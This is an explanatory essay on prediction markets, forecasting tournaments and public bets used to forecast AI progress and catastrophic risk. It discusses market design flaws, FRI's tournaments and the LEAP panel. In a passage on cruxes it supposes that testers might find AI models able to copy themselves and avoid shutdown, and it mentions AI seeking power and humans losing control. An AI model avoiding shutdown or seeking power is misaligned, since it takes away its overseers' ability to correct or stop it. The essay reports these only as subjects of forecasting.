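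The most popular question was which company would have the "best" AI model at the end of the month. "Best" means first place on Arena's text leaderboard, where users vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. Monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $143 million on Polymarket and about $10 million on Kalshi from January to October. The two sites can give different results because Polymarket's contracts are on companies and Kalshi's are on particular models. In October, Google won on Polymarket, while all three models listed on Kalshi lost. Polymarket's December rules use alphabetical order to break any tie that remains between two companies.

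High volume does not necessarily mean traders have much information. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* records that in January, $7.5 million of the $29 million traded on Polymarket's question was traded on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company with almost no chance of winning. Some traders may have been buying "no" for a small but nearly certain profit.

Traders also bet large sums on model releases and share offerings. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI model. After Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, traders could bet on the date, the stock exchange, the lead bank and the company's value. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) put the volume of these markets in the tens of millions of dollars. A capability sceptic who thinks investors overvalue AI companies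 could use some of these markets to bet on that view.

On longer-term questions, Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported $8.7 million on Kalshi's market for the best AI at the end of the year, with Anthropic's Claude at 66% in August. A June list on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, included a market with a 46% chance that OpenAI would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030. Another June list, in Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January*, included a market on whether new data centres would be banned.

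| Question | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best model each month, January–October (Polymarket) | $143 million | DeFi Rate |
| Best AI at the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | $8.7 million by August | Lance! |
| Date of Anthropic's share offering (Polymarket) | $6 million by October | The Korea Times |
| When OpenAI achieves AGI | $0.8 million by June | Solflare |
| Data-centre ban before 2027 (Polymarket) | $0.13 million by June | Struct |

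None of these markets is about whether AI will hurt anyone. The closest one involving a large company was on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October. Traders put the chance at 40% on 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Even this price is a poor measure of danger, since a company might pause because of an accident or to prevent one.

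Legal limits on contracts about harm are one reason for the gap. Another is that many of the questions worth asking are distant, conditional or hard to settle, as Astral Codex Ten found when it listed some, including whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers did not intend). Exchanges can earn plenty from sport without solving those problems. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the industry, which now trades billions of dollars a month.

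Sites that don't use real money can more easily host questions about the distant future. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, The Information found even odds on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. On Metaculus, forecasters state probabilities instead of trading, so a question such as whether Bryan Caplan will win his growth bet can stay open until 2043 without tying up anyone's savings. The drawback is that careless forecasters risk only their reputations.

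### The Claude Mythos dispute

Public markets also have trouble with resolution criteria. In March 2026 Polymarket opened a market on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos, a model the public knew about from a leak. According to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*, the rules required the release of Claude Mythos or of a model with all the features described in the leak. Trading volume reached nearly $3 million.

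On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more limited model from the same family. Shortly afterwards, the market's managers added that any model would count if its official name included "Mythos" or if Anthropic officially described it as "Mythos-class" or similar. Traders who had bet on other dates were furious. When Fanpage.it reported the dispute the next day, it was still unclear who would get paid.

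Anthropic also launched Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its name fitted the market's question, but only a small, restricted group could use it. Many people could use Fable 5, whose name did not fit. The managers wrote their clarification after the release, when it meant choosing which traders would win. They could have avoided much of the argument by saying in March how many people must have access and whether a weaker version counted.

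### Distant and unlikely events

The cost of locking up money, which made escrow unattractive for Moll's bet, also makes market prices less informative. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents now. If everyone gives the event a 10% chance, they will buy "yes" only below 6 cents and "no" only below 55 cents, which means a "yes" price above 45 cents. Nobody wants to trade at a "yes" price between 6 and 45 cents, so the price need not match the 10% chance everyone agrees on.

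| Everyone's estimate | Prices at which nobody trades, 1 year | Prices at which nobody trades, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48–52 cents | 31–69 cents |
| 10% | 10–14 cents | 6–45 cents |
| 1% | 1–6 cents | 1–39 cents |

A price of 5 cents on a disaster within a year may therefore mean that traders think it is anywhere from 1% to 5% likely. Traders can sell before the deadline, but the next buyer has to make the same calculation. Paying interest on the stakes would narrow these ranges. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), a paper on this kind of lock-up, cites a project to use an interest-bearing digital dollar as collateral.

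The gap between buying and selling prices causes similar trouble over shorter periods. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* displayed a 7% chance of a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. "Yes" cost 11.1 cents and "no" cost 96.8 cents, so a trader who put the chance anywhere between 3.2% and 11.1% had no reason to buy either. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, whereas the same eight-point gap might not matter much for a likely event.

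The risk of a settlement error can also affect a contract's price more than the small probability it is meant to measure. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance, and traders see a 1% chance that the judges will wrongly announce one, a contract that pays $1 for a disaster is worth about 1.1 cents, and about 1 cent of that comes from the possible error.

### Asking what a decision would change

Developers and risk critics often disagree about policy as well as the future. A conditional market lets them bet on what will happen if somebody makes a particular decision. If nobody makes that decision, the market cancels all trades and refunds the money.

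Suppose one market pays $1 if a serious AI incident happens in 2028, but refunds everyone unless the government adopts a slowdown of AI development by the end of 2027. A second market pays out on the same event, but refunds everyone if the government does adopt a slowdown. A risk critic who thinks a slowdown would prevent many incidents should expect a much higher price in the second market, while a developer who thinks it would prevent few should expect similar prices in both. They could run another pair of markets on economic growth to estimate how much the slowdown would reduce it.

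The logarithmic rule suits such markets because a bet on an incident, given a slowdown, leaves the market's probability of a slowdown unchanged, as Hanson proved in 2007. Someone who knows about AI accidents can therefore bet on them without also taking a view on politics.

### Why the prices can point the wrong way

Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous, because AI systems there are hard to control, and the other half are safe. The government learns something about the danger before it decides, so a slowdown follows in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones. The slowdown cuts the risk of an incident from 60% to 40% in a dangerous world and from 10% to 5% in a safe one. Out of 1,000 worlds, the results are:

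| | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | Incidents | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 400 | 100 | 160 + 5 = 165 | 165/500 = 33% |
| No slowdown | 100 | 400 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 100/500 = 20% |

The slowdown reduces risk in every world, but the prices make it look harmful. If the government slowed AI down in all 1,000 worlds, there would be 225 incidents (22.5%). If it never did, there would be 350 (35%). The slowdown therefore lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points, while market prices imply that it raises the risk by 13.

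The traders have priced the slowdown contract correctly at 33 cents, because someone who buys "yes" gets a refund in most safe worlds. It would still be a mistake to treat the difference in prices as the effect of the policy. Hospital patients are also more likely to die than people at home, but that doesn't mean hospitals are generally deadly.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post, made this argument with an example about a US presidential election. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight (2022) compared conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers record who received a treatment but don't decide who gets it. Dynomight later returned to the distinction in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A conditional probability describes what to expect if you *observe* a slowdown, which may differ from what to expect if you *impose* one.

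*Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, by Hanson, describes an experiment in which Bolton Bailey tested the idea with coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was a day before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the other market. Before the reveal, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although they knew it was slightly less likely to land heads. A contract on B was worth nearly $1 because the buyer would win if B always landed heads and get a refund if it always landed tails.

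### Trading just before the decision

Hanson accepts that the prices in this experiment were badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after people trade and is then used to make the decision. His main remedy is to announce the decision date and rely on prices from just before it, when no more information can arrive.

In the slowdown example, the government would publish its evidence and then allow a last round of trading. In a dangerous world, traders would see the evidence and price an incident at 40% with a slowdown and 60% without. In a safe world, they would price it at 5% with a slowdown and 10% without. Both pairs of prices show the slowdown's true effect. If the government kept the evidence secret, the prices would return to 33% with a slowdown and 20% without.

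Secrecy is likely to be a serious problem, because much of the evidence about dangerous AI would come from intelligence agencies or from companies' internal tests. Hanson suggests letting people trade if they have access to the decision-maker's information. That would improve the prices but bring back the problems of insider trading. Timing is also a problem, because politicians who need months to draft a slowdown cannot wait for prices that become reliable only on the last day.

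For decisions without a fixed date, Hanson proposes a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as an extra option. A government that reviews the question every three months would then need a new market each time, and perhaps a new subsidy.

### Deciding at random

The other repair is to make some decisions at random, as medical researchers do when they assign patients to treatments. Suppose the government commits to a 2% chance of tossing a coin to choose between a slowdown and no slowdown, and trades count only if the coin is tossed. Slowdowns are then equally common in dangerous and safe worlds, so the prices are 22.5% and 35%.

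However, the lottery has only a 1% chance of choosing each policy, so traders in each market get refunds 99% of the time. To give them the same reason to trade as they would have without the lottery, the organiser would have to multiply the payments by 100. The trader who stood to gain $470 or lose $916 would stand to gain $47,000 or lose $91,600, and the sponsor's largest loss would rise from $693 to about $69,300. An organiser with many questions could instead run 1,000 markets and settle only one at random, which would let traders use the same money in all of them.

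The government would also have to carry out the result of the coin toss. In a dangerous world, choosing no slowdown adds 20 percentage points to the risk of an incident. It is hard to imagine a government setting national AI policy this way. The method is more realistic for small, frequent decisions, such as which of 200 planned AI releases should get an extra month of safety testing.

### Letting the prices decide

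A decision market uses conditional prices to choose a policy. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy". Always picking the option with the better price gives traders a new reason to hide information, even when none of them cares which option wins.

Suppose the government promises to choose whichever policy has the lower market probability of an incident. The market puts that probability at 50% with a slowdown and 30% without one. One trader knows that the risk without a slowdown is 60%. If he moves the price to 60%, the government chooses the slowdown, his trade is cancelled, and he earns nothing. If he moves it only to 49%, the government goes ahead without a slowdown, and he can expect to gain $168 from a market with *b* at $1,000. He therefore profits by revealing only part of what he knows, and the public gets the riskier policy.

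*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses a fix that needs less randomness than choosing by coin toss. The rule can usually choose the option with the best price, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser scales up the payments when an unlikely option is chosen, so that a trader expects the same reward for honesty whichever option is most likely to be chosen. These scaled-up payments can again be very large.

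A company that would lose billions from a slowdown has more reason to distort prices than to trade for profit. With *b* at $1,000, it could push an incident price from 60% down to 40% and lose at most $405, even if the incident happened and its trade counted. A larger subsidy would make this more expensive and attract other traders to reverse it. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) separates the forecasts from a later vote in which people express what they want, and shows that a large enough forecasting stage limits what a participant can gain by manipulation. But the guarantee holds only if no participant's interest is too large compared with the total benefit to society, and a few giant AI companies may not meet that condition.

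Human oversight is another defence against manipulation. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how people who propose a policy can raise its conditional price without improving the policy, and concludes that such markets need human reviewers. For AI policy, developers and critics would have to agree on the reviewers, as Marcus and Brundage have to agree on their judges.

There is little practical evidence on decision markets so far. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a good record in ordinary prediction markets does not carry over to decision markets, because ordinary forecasts do not cause the events they predict. In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain project, compared a decision market with its usual grants council. Each chose five projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's digital tokens, aiming to attract more deposits to its network. The markets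 used play money and closed on 12 June, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025).

The market's choices attracted more deposits than the council's. But Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one unusually successful project, which the council had narrowly rejected. With five projects on each side, one lucky choice could easily produce such a result. The forecasts were also far too high. A reply to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) put the predicted increase at about $239 million and the actual one at about $31 million. Optimism also had to investigate separately whether the grants had caused the growth in deposits, because a project that was about to succeed anyway would have looked like an excellent choice.

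## What do forecasting tournaments offer in place of bets?

Forecasting tournaments let developers and critics compare forecasts without taking each other's money. An organiser scores their probabilities against what happens.

Forecasters in a tournament don't have to accept offers from each other, so a better-informed rival is much less of a threat. Suppose the developer has seen a favourable test and puts a new capability at 63%, while the critic has not seen it and says 30%. She would lose money to him on average if they bet at even odds. In a tournament she will probably score worse than he does, but that costs her money only if they are competing for the same prize. Her best answer is still 30%, given the evidence she has.

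A tournament can also include dozens of questions, so luck matters less than in a single bet. Organisers can ask for written reasons for forecasts, which bettors rarely have to give.

### Scores and prizes

A single forecast shows how the Brier score, in which lower is better, rewards honesty. If a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it does not happen, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. When 70% is what she really believes, her expected score is

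0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she reported 90% instead, she would score 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected score of 0.25. Reporting 50% would also give her 0.25, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

A prize for first place alone removes this incentive. Suppose 21 people enter a tournament with five unrelated questions, and everyone knows that each event has a 70% chance. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 4.8% chance of winning the prize in a draw. If one of them instead reports 100% on every question, she gets a perfect score and wins outright if all five events happen. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%, more than triple her chance in the draw. Her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30 per question, but she loses nothing by placing lower because only first place wins a prize.

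Organisers can reduce the problem by dividing the prize money among participants. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site, the human participants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Even without prize money, people can be tempted to gamble for reputation. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Someone who only wants to top that list has the same reason to exaggerate.

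### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that it recruited experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

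Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last round, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning, and participants could change their answers once more. FRI offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions it could settle within a few years. On questions about the more distant future, it rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

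The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Even if someone could score this question in 2100, the Brier score would hardly separate the groups. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.00001.

FRI hoped that each group would learn from the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to get numbers that both could accept. The participants wrote millions of words to each other over several months and were offered money for persuading people, but the gap between the two groups on AI stayed wide.

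### How the near-term forecasts scored

By mid-2025, FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
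| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84. Simply answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts still did better on AI. They gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results makes the full set 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. This greatly overstates the evidence in the experts' favour, because it treats the results as independent when the same improvements in language models produced all four.

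They did not have this advantage on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups beat educated members of the public, but not a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

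FRI also found no correlation between people's accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. So neither risk critics nor developers who think the danger is tiny can cite these scores as proof that their side forecasts better. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

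### Two camps, eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, calls the two camps of 11 "concerned" and "skeptical". The concerned camp consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

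The sceptics and the concerned camp both expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the concerned camp's was 88%. The camps disagreed about whether such AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

The participants read background material, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned camp's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two camps' odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Many participants said the discussions had not caused the changes in their forecasts.

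Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. They appear to have had different priors, or different views of what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned camp started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

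A commenter on the post thought the result counted against the concerned camp, since people with excellent forecasting records had heard its case at length and barely changed their views. The objection is reasonable, but superforecasters earned those records mainly on short-term political and economic questions, and they later predicted AI progress poorly.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

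FRI also asked the camps to find cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

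An example with invented numbers shows why a good question can do so little to bring two forecasters closer. Suppose a risk critic whose estimate is 20% thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find these abilities. She will move to 22% if they do and 12% if they don't. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% gives the finding a 30% chance and would move to 0.3% if it happened. That finding would more than double the sceptic's estimate but widen the gap between the two from 19.9 to 21.7 percentage points.

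On average, neither person expects their own estimate to change. The critic's two possible estimates average 20% when weighted by her own probabilities, but 15% when weighted by the sceptic's, because he thinks the testers will probably find nothing. Each side can therefore agree to a crux while expecting the other to move towards its view.

The camps also wanted different evidence. The concerned camp's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many ordinary measures of AI ability, which people often bet on, were weak cruxes for both.

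The camps' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When FRI asked about severe harm in the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the concerned camp gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. They differed over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned camp and 2450 for the sceptics.

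### The LEAP panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and plans to survey the same people every month until 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts, of whom 76 work in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

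In the first three surveys, FRI found no systematic difference between people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This is evidence against the idea that AI workers are unusually optimistic, but only weak evidence about the big laboratories, because most of the industry group works elsewhere.

The heads of AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert on the panel. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace, AI experts had also underestimated it but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. One LEAP forecast already looks very cautious. In 2025, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics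 problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared its hardest tier saturated.

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The survey also included a question about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The tenth survey, in June and July, covered benefits, and its results are in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In both surveys, experts gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant and a world where it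 matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

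The experts evidently think large benefits are compatible with a serious risk. If progress is rapid, they also expect rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The forecasts are conditional, so the differences between the columns may partly come from other things that tend to accompany fast progress.

Tournament questions need careful resolution criteria too. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. FRI decided this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

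### Forecasts on the record

People can also publish probabilities and score themselves later, without an organiser, an opponent or a prize. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, published ten such forecasts in January 2026. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

By August, AI had clearly reached two of the first five milestones by finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Cotra was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party and confident that it could not yet organise a wedding. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

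Forecasters who score themselves can mark generously. Cotra later found it hard to score one of her 20% forecasts, about a paper for a top mathematics journal. Her Brier score on that question is 0.64 if the event counts as having happened and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over ten questions, the choice changes her average by 0.06, compared with the average of 0.16 that an honest forecaster using only 80% and 20% expects. Cotra described the ambiguity openly, but someone who wanted to look good could settle such cases in their own favour or stop mentioning the forecasts.

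Published forecasts can still reveal mistakes that would stay hidden in an argument. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the leading AI companies' combined revenue would reach a rate of about $17 billion a year by the end of 2025. Planned Obsolescence reports that it reached $30.5 billion, and that she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks. She also gave a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. Few opponents would bother to bet on a probability that small, but publishing it shows readers that a person can worry about AI and still expect a fairly ordinary year. A public forecast can also help people find someone to bet against. Under the January post, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines.

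### Rewarding agreement with another group

FRI cannot wait until 2100 to award prizes, and nobody could collect them if AI had killed everyone by then. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions.

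Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, the truth is the obvious answer to give. But people could also agree on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win only if all three agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If one of them always does the serious work and the others know it, the others have to do it too in order to match that answer.

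This solution assumes that people who work hard will reach the same answer. AI risk is a difficult case because the two camps worked hard for eight weeks and finished with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

Reciprocal scoring has done well on easier subjects. In an experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring or to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group with no incentive to be accurate. In another study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They assumed the government adopted each policy immediately, so they didn't have to guess what sort of crisis would prompt it. Reciprocal scoring could therefore avoid the bias in conditional markets on an AI slowdown.

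Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other offers no protection against a shared error. Suppose FRI had scored the superforecasters' Olympiad forecasts only this way. Someone who privately thought AI had a 50% chance of gold would have done best by reporting about 2.3%, and the people who were most wrong about AI could have had nearly perfect scores. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, but that is less reassuring on AI, where those records turned out to be a poor guide. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores. The accuracy scores would at least expose people who keep making the same mistake on questions whose answers become known.

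Predictions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that someone could answer 23% whether they were almost certain of that vote share or only slightly confident in it, and FRI corrected the wording.

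### Does private information enter tournaments?

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to ignore anything that only they know. Karger and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who has read a useful article in a rare language. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But large teams don't help with a confidential test result. If outsiders can't find it, a team of any size will miss it, and an employee who has seen it still has a reason to forecast as if he had not.

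Ordinary scoring gives an employee only a small reward for using his test result. If the result lets him say 63% instead of 30%, his expected Brier score on that question improves by 0.11, which improves his average across a 50-question tournament by 0.002. The total prize for human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup was $5,000, while Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. An employee willing to break the rules for money will therefore choose the market over a tournament.

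An honest employee also has reasons to hold back. His duty of confidentiality applies whatever the size of the prize, so he cannot cite a secret test score in his written reasons. If he uses the score without saying so, other participants will see an unusual forecast with no supporting argument and will probably discount it.

LEAP's 20 laboratory employees would have little influence on a median across more than 300 experts, even if they used everything they knew. If they all moved their forecasts from below the median to above it, the median would shift by at most 20 places in the ranking. On a prediction market, one confident insider with enough money can move the price. To learn from laboratory staff, a tournament organiser could publish their median separately, but with so few people, their employers might be able to guess who said what.

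Forecasters' lack of inside information may hurt tournaments less than one would expect. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, claims that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The analysts were trading in an internal prediction market, so part of the difference may come from how the organisers combined the forecasts. Secret information is also likely to matter more for a question about an AI model due next month than for one about a foreign election.

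AI systems have started to compete with human forecasters, and in September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard where several leading models estimate the risk of catastrophes, including those caused by AI. These models can read far more news and data than a person can, but they have no access to companies' unpublished tests. Critics may also hesitate to rely on models built by the companies whose products they worry about.

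## What do wagers prove in arguments about AI risk?

People who argue about AI in public usually challenge an opponent to bet instead of waiting for a forecasting tournament. They later cite the result, or the opponent's refusal, as if it settled the argument. Several economists think this is a good habit.

### The case for betting

Robin Hanson proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995) that people bet on disputed scientific questions in open markets. Everyone could see the consensus in the odds, and a researcher who was right early could profit even if colleagues thought the idea was silly.

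The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the idea to pundits. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver offered a television host a $1,000 bet on the American presidential election, and the public editor of the New York Times, which ran Silver's blog, objected. Tabarrok answered in *A Bet Is a Tax on Bullshit* that betting costs more for people who don't believe what they say. If a pundit who claims an event is 80% likely is offered a $1,000 bet on it at even odds, he expects to gain $600 by accepting if he believes his claim, but to lose $200 if he privately thinks the chance is 40%.

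Bryan Caplan follows his own "Bettor's Oath," which commits anyone who takes it to respond to a challenge by betting, refining the claim or taking it back. He also keeps a public list of his wagers, which makes his losses harder to forget.

### Wealth, publicity and easy wins

Betting does less to deter bluffing when the bettor is rich. To someone with $200 billion, half a million dollars is like 50 cents to someone with $200,000, so a very rich person can afford to bluff at that price for years.

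Poorer people also have good reasons to refuse bets they expect to profit from. On MacAskill's terms in the growth bet, someone who gives fast growth a 30% chance would be risking $10,000 to win $40,000, and would gain $5,000 on average. But economists commonly assume that doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to her however much she has. If so, and her savings are $30,000, she should refuse unless she puts the chance above 32%, because she might lose a third of them. With $1 million, she could accept at anything above 20.4%, so a richer person can look more confident even when both give fast growth the same chance.

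Smaller stakes would let more people take part, but bluffing would then cost almost nothing. Some stakes are large, though. Andrew Ho stands to lose $200,000 in total under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, and it is hard to believe anyone would risk that much for show.

Bettors often want publicity, and some admit it. Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks people exaggerate what AI will do, said he was offering a bet in 2026 to "get a little juice" instead of repeating his arguments. Greg Colbourn, who took €10,000 in a bet on human extinction, wrote in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact, and that he had offered to bet up to $250,000. If the attention is worth $500 to the pundit who privately puts the probability at 40%, he comes out $300 ahead on average by taking the bet. He may lose in public, but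 only years later, when few people are watching.

A winning record can mislead too. One reader of Caplan's blog thought Caplan had been almost ridiculously likely to win many of his even-odds bets. Twenty straight wins would have a one-in-a-million chance if each bet were a coin toss, but a 36% chance if he were 95% likely to win each one. Winning such lopsided bets shows that the bettor is good at finding people who will accept poor odds, but not that he is good at answering hard questions.

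These objections make a willingness to bet weaker evidence of sincerity. They matter less for another benefit of betting, which is that it makes people write down a claim and a date. But publishing a forecast does that too, without anyone staking money.

### An Olympiad gold medal

The best-documented test of what one result can show is a bet, with no money at stake, between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In November 2021 they argued about how AI would take off. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap to overwhelmingly powerful systems, known as a hard takeoff. Christiano thought a more gradual change was more likely, with the economy speeding up first. They looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

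Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had first considered a harder test, solving the most difficult problem, and gave that a 4% chance.

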